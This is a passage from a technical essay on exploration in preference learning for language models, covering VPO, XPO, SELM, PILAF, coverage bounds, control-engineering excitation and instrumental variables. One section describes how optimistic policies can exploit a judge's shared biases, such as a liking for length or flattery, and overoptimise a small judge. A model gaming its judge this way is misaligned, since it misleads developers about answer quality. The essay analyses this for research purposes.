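A wrong parameter can fit the data better than the true one by chance. But with finitely many candidates, its advantage in log-likelihood stays bounded, so dividing by a growing $\alpha$ sends the right-hand side to zero. Hence $J(\bar\theta)\ge J(\theta_*)$, the two rewards are equal, and the policy is optimal in the long run, even if the estimate is still wrong about inferior options.

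Mete and colleagues, who include Kumar, describe this as the first method to reach the optimal average reward without forced exploration, meaning trials scheduled regardless of the estimates. It is an early form of what researchers now call optimism in the face of uncertainty. Acting on an optimistic guess earns a high reward if the guess is right and otherwise produces the data that correct it.

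### How much reward the learner loses on the way

The 1982 result doesn't cover how long the learning takes. Later work measures this by regret, the total reward lost compared with using the best policy from the start. In *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) bounded the regret when each option $a$ has a known feature vector $x_a$ and gives a reward of $\theta_*^\top x_a$ plus fresh noise. They treat the noise as normal with variance 1 and add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to keep the parameters small.

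The penalised log-likelihood is then a quadratic function with its peak at the penalised least-squares estimate $\hat\theta_t$. Adding $\alpha(t)\,\theta^\top x_a$ moves the peak by $\alpha(t)V_t^{-1}x_a$, and comparing the heights of the new peaks gives a simple rule. The learner picks the option with the largest index,

$$\hat\theta_t^\top x_a + \frac{\alpha(t)}{2}\,x_a^\top V_t^{-1}x_a, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t}x_s x_s^\top.$$

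The second term is a bonus for options unlike those the learner has tried. For a single option with $n$ trials, it equals $\alpha(t)/(2(\lambda+n))$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha(t)=\sqrt t$, worked examples that have failed twice have an index of $\sqrt t/6$, which exceeds 0.5 once $t$ passes 9. The policy returns to them well before the 115th answer because two failures are weaker evidence when the assumed noise is this large.

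With $\alpha(t)=\sqrt t$, Hung and colleagues proved that regret after $T$ choices is at most of order $\sqrt T\log T$, so the average loss per choice goes to zero. The noise doesn't have to be normal. A modified rule achieves the same rate in generalised linear models, which include the logistic function behind Bradley-Terry. However, each observation in that setting concerns one option rather than a pair.

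Mete and colleagues obtained regret of order $\log T$ for systems whose state changes over time. Their guarantee requires the constant in $\alpha(t)$ to exceed a threshold that depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies, which a learner wouldn't normally know. Hung and Hsieh extended the idea to rewards modelled by a neural network and proved a regret rate of about $\sqrt T$ for networks wide enough to behave almost linearly in their parameters. One of their algorithms fits a separate set of network parameters for each option at every step, which is feasible for a few options but impossible for all the responses a language model could write.

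### Value-incentivized preference optimization

In 2024, Mei and colleagues applied the idea to RLHF in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), citing Kumar and Becker. They avoid fitting a model for each response by using the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. For a reward function $r$, its maximum is $J(r)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log Z(x)$. The natural step would be to fit $r$ by maximising the log-likelihood of the comparisons plus $\alpha J(r)$.

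This fails because the comparisons leave a shift $c(x)$ in the rewards undetermined. Such a shift raises $J(r)$ by its average, so the objective could rise forever without favouring any response over another. Mei and colleagues therefore set the average reward to zero under a fixed calibration distribution, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, do the equivalent by subtracting the average:

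$$J_{\text{cal}}(r) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\,r(x,y).$$

A shift $c(x)$ now raises both terms equally and cancels. The tilt therefore favours reward functions under which a policy could do much better than the calibration responses.

Let $\pi_r$ be the best policy for $r$. Substituting $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, the identity behind DPO, removes the intractable $Z$:

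$$J_{\text{cal}}(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The reference policy contributes only a constant here, so developers can train the policy directly by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the usual DPO loss, the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons.

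In practice, optimism means making the calibration responses less likely. Other responses then become more likely, because probabilities add up to one. The comparisons limit this shift for responses that judges have seen, but where there are no comparisons, little constrains the extra term. It can fall without limit as the probability of a single calibration response approaches zero. The theory avoids this by assuming that the reward parameters are bounded.

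For rewards linear in $d$ features, Mei and colleagues proved that regret grows like $\sqrt T$, as it does for standard exploration methods with numerical rewards. Their bound also contains the factor $e^{2C+C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward parameters. With $C=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 163,000, and with $\beta=0.01$ it is about $10^{44}$. The bound shows that the method eventually works but gives no useful estimate of how many comparisons it needs.

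### The opposite sign for a fixed dataset

When developers can't collect new comparisons, Mei and colleagues reverse the sign of the tilt so that it favours reward functions with a lower achievable reward. An optimistic reward model needs new judgements to correct its overestimates, and a fixed dataset provides none.

Suppose the data contain a single trial of a third kind of answer, and it succeeded. Maximum likelihood estimates this kind's success rate at 100%, so the policy would always use it. The pessimistic estimate is the success rate $b$ that minimises $-\log b + \alpha\max(0.5,\,b)$. With $\alpha=10$, that is 50%, the same as for plain answers.

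Mei and colleagues show that this amounts to preparing for the worst plausible case. The resulting policy solves

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big[J(r,\pi) + \frac1\alpha\,\ell(r)\Big],$$

where $J(r,\pi)$ is the KL-penalised value of $\pi$ under $r$, and $\ell(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood, which makes reward functions that fit badly costly to choose. In the example, ignoring the KL penalty, this policy uses the new kind of answer one time in five.

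For a language model, reversing the sign makes the calibration responses more likely. If the developer calibrates on the preferred responses in the dataset, the extra term becomes ordinary supervised training on those responses. Other researchers had already added this training to DPO to stop it from making the preferred responses less likely.

Mei and colleagues tested the pessimistic version on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by pairing each correct answer with wrong ones. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. This supports using pessimism to prevent overoptimisation, but every question in the test has a right answer, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles open-ended preferences.

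### Two related methods

Two other teams published similar objectives in the same month. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO) that online DPO can get stuck even with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, some reference policy will, with constant probability, keep online DPO at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds when $\beta=0.02$, 134,000 when $\beta=0.01$ and 36 billion when $\beta=0.005$.

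Suppose $\beta=0.01$ and the reference policy writes the better of two responses once in 270,000 attempts. If the better response's reward is higher by 0.5, the best policy multiplies its odds by $e^{50}$ and writes it almost every time. But if the developer samples two responses per round, the better one should take about 134,000 rounds to appear. Until then, every comparison is between two copies of the worse response and carries no information. Sampling from the current policy doesn't help, because nothing in its training so far has made the better response more likely.

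XPO adds nearly the same term to the DPO loss as VPO does, but draws one response in each pair from the reference policy. Comparing the two responses tests whether the policy improves on the reference by as much as the optimistic model predicts. Xie and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective grows like $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$, without the factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The coverability coefficient, $C_{\text{cov}}$, is the smallest number for which some single distribution gives every response at least $1/C_{\text{cov}}$ of the probability that any candidate policy gives it. When only two responses are possible, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, however unlikely the better one is under the reference policy.

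Nobody knows how large this coefficient is for real language models, and in the worst case it is as large as the number of possible responses. The guarantee also assumes that the developer finds the exact minimum of the objective. Xie and colleagues expect this to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks, but their method has the greatest theoretical advantage when $\beta$ is small.

In *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM), Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) consider two reward models that fit all the comparisons equally well but assign different rewards to responses nobody has judged. The ordinary loss is the same for both, so SELM favors the one with the higher maximum reward. The policy then produces the response they score differently, and a judge can show which model is right. Their derivation leads to VPO's objective with the reference policy as the calibration distribution. They also use Xie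 and colleagues' technique to prove a regret bound, but for an algorithm closer to XPO than to the one they ran.

Chen and colleagues describe a later refinement by Li and Yan (2025), who argue that a fixed calibration distribution can hinder exploration and replace it with the current policy. The tilt then favours reward models under which the policy could still improve on what it does now, and no longer counts improvements it has already made. Li and Yan also draw one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the previous one. For a finite set of separate options, their method's regret is of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or $T^{0.52}$ when $\beta=0.1$, without the exponential factor in VPO's bound. This is a much better guarantee for VPO's approach, but it covers only a setting far simpler than language.

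### Do the optimistic methods explore better?

The most direct evidence comes from small simulations where the true rewards are known. Mei and colleagues ran VPO on a bandit with ten options and averaged the results over 50 runs. With a suitable $\alpha$, VPO lost slightly more reward than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds but less in the long run, as the theory predicts.

All three teams compared their method with iterated DPO on language models, over three rounds of new data, using an AI model as the judge. The table shows length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures the percentage of answers that another AI judge prefers to a reference model's. Each cell lists the optimistic method's score first, then DPO's.

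| Method and starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B | 22.14 / 23.27 | 24.65 / 23.68 | 29.35 / 27.33 |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 20.52 / 20.53 | 21.84 / 22.12 | 24.25 / 22.19 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.09 / 30.89 | 33.53 / 33.91 | 34.67 / 33.17 |
| VPO, Zephyr-7B | 22.53 / 20.53 | 21.84 / 22.12 | 22.15 / 22.19 |

In the first round, both methods learn from responses by the same starting model, so better exploration can only show up later. Consistent with this, XPO and SELM show little or no benefit at first and a gain of 1.5 to 2.1 points by the third round. VPO's best score, which Mei and colleagues emphasise, instead comes from the first round, where exploration can't explain it, and VPO has lost its lead by the end.

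The gains are also small compared with the noise. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points. VPO and SELM use almost the same objective and were compared against the same DPO scores on Zephyr-7B, yet their final scores differ by 2.1 points, which is as large as SELM's whole advantage over DPO.

Other benchmarks also favor the optimistic methods, but not conclusively. After three rounds, XPO led DPO by 27.2 to 24.9 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and by 76.0% to 72.9% on school mathematics problems. SELM's average over six academic tests was 0.5 points higher than DPO's for Zephyr and 0.2 higher for Llama. Xie and colleagues also evaluated a model trained without optimism, by sampling eight responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. It beat XPO on AlpacaEval with a score of 31.7 but trailed it on Arena-Hard with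 23.1, and it needed four times as many responses. None of these tests measures whether the optimistic policies found good kinds of response that DPO never produced, which is what the theory is about.

### Does optimism reward the reward model's mistakes?

A reward model can be wrong about text unlike anything in its data, and an optimistic method looks for responses that the model might be underrating. Many of these will be bad. According to the theory, this problem is temporary, since judges mark the bad responses down and the model improves. But a model with many parameters can be wrong in many ways, and judges have to rule these out one by one. VPO's regret bound for linear rewards grows with the square root of the number of features.

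However, judges don't correct a reward model's mistakes if they share them, such as a fixed preference for length or flattery. If the policy tries a flattering response and the judge likes it, the comparison confirms the reward model's optimistic estimate. A method that explores more efficiently will find the judge's weaknesses sooner.

SELM's results contain a hint of this. Its judge during training was PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that increasing $\alpha$ moved the policy's responses towards higher PairRM scores, but too large an $\alpha$ made SELM less effective on AlpacaEval, which uses a different judge. Overoptimising PairRM would produce this pattern, but so would moving the policy too far from its data for other reasons. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish the two.

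The number of rounds matters too. Kumar and Becker's learner can correct its estimate after every observation, indefinitely, but a developer who collects comparisons in three large batches has only a few chances to correct an optimistic mistake. No new data can correct the fit made after the last batch, so it is like a fit to a fixed dataset, for which Mei and colleagues recommend pessimism. Chen and colleagues remark that some settings may require carefully combining optimism and pessimism. One option would be to collect the data with optimistic policies and then train a neutral or pessimistic one for release. All the scores in the table come from policies trained with the optimistic term in every round, including the last.

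## How much exploration does a reward model need?

An optimistic reward estimate steers the policy towards responses with few judgements, but doesn't determine how much the data must vary. Control engineers have a condition for how much variation is enough, and several ways to meet it while a system is running.

### When inputs vary enough

Take the plant from the earlier example, $y(t) = 0.8\,y(t-1) + 0.5\,u(t-1) + e(t)$, where the engineer wants to estimate both coefficients. Let $\phi_t$ be the vector of quantities that the coefficients multiply, here $y(t-1)$ and $u(t-1)$. The data are persistently exciting if the matrix

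$$M = \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N \phi_t\phi_t^\top$$

has full rank. For any direction $v$, the number $v^\top M v$ is the average of $(v^\top\phi_t)^2$. The matrix therefore loses rank when some combination of the quantities never varies from zero, and the data then can't determine the matching combination of coefficients.

A good controller creates such a combination. The rule $u(t) = -1.6\,y(t)$ keeps this plant's output as steady as possible, because $0.5\times1.6$ cancels the 0.8 and leaves only the new shock, $y(t)=e(t)$. With shocks of variance 1, the output's variance falls from 2.78 without control to 1. But $u+1.6y$ is now always zero, and

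$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1.6\\ -1.6 & 2.56\end{pmatrix}$$

has a determinant of zero. Any fixed rule of the form $u=gy$ would cause the same loss of rank, but a good one also suppresses variation in the output.

### How engineers add variation

The simplest remedy is to add a random test signal $w$ to the input, so that $u = -1.6y + w$. If $w$ has variance $s^2$, the determinant of $M$ becomes $s^2(1+0.25s^2)$ and the output's variance rises to $1+0.25s^2$. A test signal of variance 1 restores full rank but increases the output's variance by 25%.

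Mišković, Karimi and colleagues, in *Closed-loop Identification of Multivariable Systems*, studied plants with several reference signals and proved that exciting another one never makes the estimates less accurate, provided the model can represent the true plant. They also explain that engineers may still leave a reference alone if, for example, it sets product quality, because exciting it means manufacturing goods of uneven quality. Noise alone can supply the variation when the controller is complex enough, but the engineer may then need an unreasonably long data record.

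Another remedy is to switch between two controllers. Under $u=gy$, an engineer can learn only the sum $0.8+0.5g$ from the records. The engineer measures 0.5 with $g=-0.6$ and 0 with $g=-1.6$. The sum changes by 0.5 when $g$ changes by 1, so the input's coefficient is 0.5 and the other coefficient is 0.8. Gustavsson and colleagues proved that without a test signal, an engineer needs at least $1+n_u/n_y$ controllers for a plant with $n_u$ inputs and $n_y$ outputs, so two are enough for one input and one output. They add that it may be easier to find two acceptable controllers than one that performs well enough to leave room for a test signal.

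Engineers can also choose the least disruptive input that achieves the accuracy they need, or the most accurate experiment whose disruption they can tolerate. Gustavsson and colleagues solved the second problem for a first-order plant, measuring accuracy by the determinant of the information matrix $M$. The table applies their solution to the example plant, with the variance of its output limited to 3.

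| Experiment | Variance of test signal | Determinant of $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| No controller, random test signal | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| $u=-1.6y$ plus random test signal | 8 | 24 |
| $u=0.03y$ half the time, $u=-3.23y$ the other half | None | 24 |

Without a controller, the plant's own noise uses up 2.78 of the permitted 3. The controller removes most of that noise, allowing a test signal 25 times as strong. The standard error of the input's estimated coefficient is then one-fifth as large, although the other coefficient becomes about 1.4 times less precise. Gustavsson and colleagues proved that no open-loop input can match the optimum, except in a degenerate case. Their resulting rule of thumb is to steady the output as much as possible, then add a random signal until the output varies as much as permitted. The best controller depends on the plant the engineer is trying to estimate, so they suggest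 starting with a self-tuning one.

### Dual control

These methods treat the test signal as separate from control. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed a method he called dual control, which chooses every input both for its immediate result and for how much the information it reveals would improve later inputs.

Suppose plain answers succeed half the time, and a developer thinks there is a 0.3 probability that answers with a worked example succeed 80% of the time and a 0.7 probability that they succeed 30% of the time. The expected success rate with a worked example is 45%, so a developer who considers only the next answer never tries one. A single trial loses 0.05 successes on average. But there is a 45% chance that it succeeds, which would raise the expected rate to 56.7%, and the developer would then gain 0.067 successes on every later answer by switching to worked examples.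 Averaged over both outcomes, the trial adds 0.03 successes per later answer, so it is worthwhile if at least two more answers follow.

The right amount of exploration depends on how many later decisions will use the result. A full solution has to consider every possible sequence of future results, which is feasible only for very small problems. Optimistic estimates and random test signals are approximations that require less computation.

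### What one comparison teaches

For a reward model, the counterpart of $\phi_t\phi_t^\top$ is $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, which each comparison adds to the information matrix. Here $z$ is again the difference in features, and $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the first response. A comparison is therefore informative when the responses' features differ a lot and $p$ is near 1/2. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) derives the same expression for reward models in general, with the difference between the two rewards' gradients in place of $z$.

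These aims conflict when the difference between the responses also makes one better. Suppose the responses differ in one feature, and each unit of it adds one point of reward. A reward gap of $d$ then means a feature difference of $d$, and the comparison carries information $d^2p(1-p)$ about the feature's worth.

| Reward gap | Chance the better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Information about the feature |
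|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.021 |

One comparison at a gap of 2.4 gives as much information as about 44 at a gap of 0.2, where the responses are nearly identical, or about 20 at a gap of 8, where the result is almost certain. When responses differ in several features, a developer can choose pairs that differ substantially but still have an uncertain result. For example, a clear but dry answer and a lively but vague one may be equally good overall, which gives the maximum $p(1-p)$ of 0.25, and the judge's choice shows how the judge weighs clarity against liveliness.

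Asghari and colleagues asked a model whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. Two of its sixteen answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." This pair is useless because a judge's choice between the two provides little information about sentiment. The researchers' algorithm instead selected "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison.

### A policy that stops varying

Training a policy makes uninformative pairs more common. Researchers measure a policy's variety by its entropy, the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over its own responses. Suppose a policy starts with two equally likely styles, A and B, and the reward model scores A 0.5 higher than B. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy writes B in about one of every 150 responses. Its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.04, and the share of pairs that contain both styles falls from one in two to one in 75.

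If the true gap is near 0.5, a developer needs about 425 mixed pairs to estimate it with a standard error of 0.1. Getting them takes about 850 comparisons with the initial policy and 32,000 with the trained policy. The better the policy fits the reward model, the more slowly new judgements can correct the reward model. Slow correction does no harm if A really is better by 0.5, but it matters when the estimate came from a small or unlucky sample, or when the judges' guidelines have changed since.

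### Does the KL penalty keep enough variety?

Coverage describes how well the data match a good policy. One common measure, the coverage coefficient, is the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's probability under a good policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. If a good policy includes a worked example 90% of the time and the data-collecting policy does so 1% of the time, the coefficient is at least 90.

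*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compares a fixed sampling policy with one updated during training. With $n$ comparisons from a fixed reference policy, the error shrinks slowly, like $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is a coverage coefficient. A learner that draws both responses from its current policy can do better, because after a first batch of about $C$ comparisons it can move to a policy with better coverage, which makes the next batch more useful. According to the paper, ordinary on-policy DPO gets this benefit without added exploration.

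The size of the first batch explains why this result is compatible with Xie and colleagues' proof that online DPO can get stuck. In the example where the reference policy wrote the better response once in 270,000 attempts, $C$ is about 270,000. Sampling from the current policy works well once some good responses have appeared, but the first batch may have to be very large to include any.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the KL penalty keeps responses varied enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward function gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability, so every response the reference policy can write remains possible. Their algorithm draws one response from the optimal policy under the current reward estimate and the other from the reference policy,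 with no bonus for uncertainty. They prove that its regret grows only like $\log T$, and in their simulations it performed about as well as optimistic methods.

However, the bound also contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. If everything else were equal, a regret of $e^{1/\beta}\log T$ would fall below one of $\sqrt T$ after about 210 comparisons with $\beta=1$, but only after 340 billion with $\beta=0.1$. A strong penalty provides enough variation by keeping the policy close to its starting point, but at the weaker penalties developers often use, the guarantee is too loose to show that exploration is unnecessary.

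*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the exponential factor and allows many penalties besides KL, but it assumes that the available responses cover the feature space well enough, which is close to assuming persistent excitation. Its bound for greedy sampling also grows with the fourth power of the number of features, which is $2.8\times10^{14}$ for a reward model with 4,096 features. For problems with many features, the paper analyses a strategy that explores first and then commits to the resulting estimate. The bound for this strategy depends on the complexity of the preferences instead of the number of features, but its regret grows like $\sqrt T$.

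Diverse prompts are another possible source of variation, as in the ranking algorithm of Lu and colleagues. With a single policy, however, responses can vary across prompts without varying within pairs, and excitation has to come from differences within pairs. Suppose the policy always uses lists for recipes and never for letters. The data contain many responses in each format, but both responses to any one prompt have the same format, so the format's value cancels from every comparison.

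### Large reward gaps and the choice of opponent

Drawing one response in each comparison from the reference policy guarantees contrast, but the contrast can be too great to rank good responses efficiently. Suppose two good responses score 8 and 9 points above a typical reference response. The reference response beats the first about 3.4 times in 10,000 and the second about 1.2 times, so telling the two good responses apart this way takes tens of thousands of comparisons. Comparing them directly takes only a few dozen, because the better one wins 73% of the time.

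Most guarantees require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because their proofs divide by $p(1-p)$ to turn an error in a predicted probability $p$ into an error in reward. When the reward gap $d$ is large, $p(1-p)$ shrinks like $e^{-d}$. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scaling is a real limitation of the algorithms, not just of the proofs. It matters most for questions with one correct answer, where a judge almost always prefers the right response.

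Their algorithm, SE-POPO, divides training into intervals. In each interval, it compares the current policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, the policy from the previous interval. The opponent improves along with the policy, so the reward gaps between their responses stay small enough for the comparisons to be informative. An optimistic term favours reward functions under which the policy would beat this opponent more often. The number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, which answers a question that Xie and colleagues left open.

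Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, choose the opponent separately for each prompt. One response is the best under the current estimate. The other scores well under the estimate but might, under another reward function that fits the data, be better still. Because the algorithm tries to make both responses good, their rewards end up close together. For rewards between $-B$ and $B$ that are linear in $d$ features, regret is of order

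$$d\sqrt{BT} + \frac{d^2B^2}{[\sigma'(2B)]^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma'(2B)$ is $p(1-p)$ at the largest possible gap. The exponential part no longer multiplies $\sqrt T$, but it can still dominate for a very long time. With one feature and $B=1$, the first term overtakes the second after about 8,000 comparisons. With $B=4$, it takes about $5\times10^{15}$. The algorithm must also search over all reward functions that fit the data at every step, which would be very expensive for a language model.

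### Randomising or selecting the pair

A developer can make responses more varied by raising the sampling temperature. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example with styles A and B, treating each response as a single choice, this raises the share of B from 0.7% to 7.6% and the share of mixed pairs from 1.3% to 14%. Real models apply the temperature to every word, so a setting that adds useful variety to short answers can make long ones incoherent. The added variety is also not targeted at what the reward model has yet to learn. None of the guarantees above covers this method, and none of these studies measures how many labels it saves.

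Thompson sampling makes the variation depend on uncertainty. The learner draws a reward function at random, with probability based on how well it explains the data, and acts as if it were true. Suppose the developer initially considered every success rate for worked examples equally likely, and both worked examples failed, as in the earlier case. A random draw then rates worked examples above plain answers one time in eight. After five failures in total, this falls to one in 64, so the policy explores less as the evidence accumulates but never stops.

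Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove that a version of Thompson sampling has regret of order $\sqrt T$. They also find that drawing one response from a new policy and the other from an older one balances exploration and exploitation. Their result is theoretical, and they don't estimate how many labels the method saves. The bound also grows with the inverse of the preference function's smallest slope. They set this inverse to 2 for Bradley-Terry, but it is at least 4 because the logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, and it grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

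Active selection uses uncertainty to choose among responses the policy has already written. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to their reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. For each prompt, they sent the judge the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. Combined with online training, this reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of more than ten, as described earlier. By their account, earlier active methods had achieved a factor of two to five. They also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extends fitted curves far beyond the data, to a billion labels for the offline method.

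Selection can fail when features are strongly correlated. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) trained agents to reach a goal in a small grid while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in runs that end at the goal, still water predicts success. A reward model can easily learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. The table shows the average true return over five runs on two of their six tasks.

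| How the algorithm chose comparisons | Empty grid | Grid with lava |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| Pairs with the highest expected information | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Pairs that rule out the most reward functions | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| Ranking of whole runs, chosen for information | 18.1 | 17.7 |

The two methods that selected pairs were often statistically indistinguishable from standard RLHF. The ranking method did better by placing each chosen run in a complete order and deriving many comparisons from that order, though the statistical support for its advantage was modest. All four methods used a fixed collection of runs. If still water and success had coincided in every run, no selection rule could have separated them without the collection of different runs.

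### PILAF

Feng and colleagues' method, PILAF, starts from the way $p(1-p)$ reduces the influence of lopsided pairs. Such pairs count for less when a developer fits the reward model, even though the policy's true objective gives them no such discount. PILAF compensates by drawing them more often, in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} = 2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the estimated reward gap. A pair with a gap of 4 becomes about 14 times as frequent, relative to pairs with no gap, as it would be under ordinary sampling.

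The terms in this sum show how to draw the pairs. The constant corresponds to drawing both responses from the current policy $\pi$. The exponentials correspond to drawing one response from a policy proportional to $\pi e^{r}$, which favours responses with high estimated rewards, and the other from a policy proportional to $\pi e^{-r}$, which favours those with low estimated rewards. In practice, PILAF uses each kind of pair half the time. It approximates the last two policies word by word, by slightly exaggerating or reducing the changes that training has made to the reference policy.

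In theory, fitting the reward model to the comparisons moves the policy, to a first approximation, in the direction that most improves the true objective. If the model can represent the true reward, the policy's shortfall from the optimum in large samples is of order $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of comparisons.

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model as the judge and $\beta=0.1$. Each cell in the table gives the judge's average reward (higher is better), then the KL divergence from the reference policy (lower is better).

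| How the pair is drawn | Iterated DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the current policy | −10.16 / 35.2 | −4.96 / 21.5 |
| Best and worst of eight, by the policy's own estimate | −10.13 / 32.4 | −5.54 / 12.4 |
| One current, one reference (with XPO's loss) | −10.51 / 22.9 | −6.42 / 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 / 25.0 | −4.88 / 15.4 |

PILAF had the highest reward in both settings and the best combination of reward and divergence. In the iterated setting, it matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% fewer labels. Generating each pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as it does with ordinary sampling. The reduction in labels covers a single round of collection, since all the methods began from a policy trained in an earlier round.

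In another test, Feng and colleagues started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. With ordinary sampling, the policy moved quickly away from the reference while its reward gains shrank. PILAF fluctuated at first but reached a higher reward with much lower divergence. Extra variation should help most in this situation, because the policy's confidence comes from overfitting.

PILAF's 40% and Asghari and colleagues' factor of ten aren't directly comparable. The 40% is measured against other methods that also collect fresh responses, while the factor of ten includes the benefit of moving from offline to online collection. Both experiments used simulated judges, so neither shows how much human annotation the methods would save.

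### Who sees the worse answers?

A developer who pays annotators can explore without affecting users, because the policy that collects data can be more random than the one released. For example, Asghari and colleagues generated responses for comparison by sampling each word from the five most probable, but evaluated a policy that always chose the most probable word.

When judgements come from ordinary use, as they do at Cursor, users see the experiments. Suppose a product shows two answers side by side, and the style under test is worse by 0.5 points of reward. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 425 comparisons, and users lose about 213 points in total. Running the test on 1% of traffic instead of 10% spreads the same loss over more time, and delays any benefit if the new style is better. The developer can reduce the loss by stopping early when the style is clearly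 worse, or by accepting a less precise estimate.

One way to set the amount of exploration, suggested by Gustavsson and colleagues' rule of thumb, is to train the best available policy, decide how much average quality to give up, and deliberately vary the policy's answers within that limit. Randomly varying one feature, such as whether an answer opens with a summary, loses less quality to unneeded variation than raising the temperature, which also varies everything else. This random variation can also serve as an instrument against persistent errors. For answers that could cause serious harm, such as wrong medical advice, the acceptable loss of quality for users may have to be zero, and the reward model can then learn about those answers only from annotators.

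## Can instrumental variables remove the bias?

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a source of variation in the input that is unrelated to the error in the output. Economists developed the method for questions they can't settle by experiment. Suppose an airline wants to know how ticket prices affect sales. Holidays raise both demand and prices, so a plain regression may suggest that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also affect prices, but not how many people want to travel, so the airline can use the price changes they cause to estimate the effect of price on sales. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and traces the method to a 1928 book on tariffs by the economist Philip Wright.

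In a control loop, the reference signal can serve as an instrument, as fuel costs can. In RLHF, the developer can create an instrument by randomising something and recording the result.

### The estimator and its conditions

Take an output $y = bu + v$, where the input $u$ is correlated with the error $v$. For any other variable $z$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,y) = b\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,u) + \mathrm{Cov}(z,v).$$

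If the last term is zero and $\mathrm{Cov}(z,u)$ is not, dividing gives

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(z,u)}.$$

Ordinary least squares is the same formula with $z=u$, which is why it fails when the input is correlated with the error. A valid instrument has to meet three conditions:

- Relevance: $z$ moves the input.
- Independence: $z$ has no causes in common with the error.
- Exclusion: $z$ affects the output only through the input.

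Independence and exclusion together make $\mathrm{Cov}(z,v)$ zero, because any direct effect of $z$ on the output would be part of $v$. A developer can use the data to test whether an instrument is relevant, but not whether a single instrument meets the other two conditions, because nobody observes $v$. Randomisation guarantees independence but not exclusion. Even if a developer tosses a coin to decide which of two instructions a chatbot receives, the instruction may still change its answers in several ways at once.

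### The reference signal as an instrument

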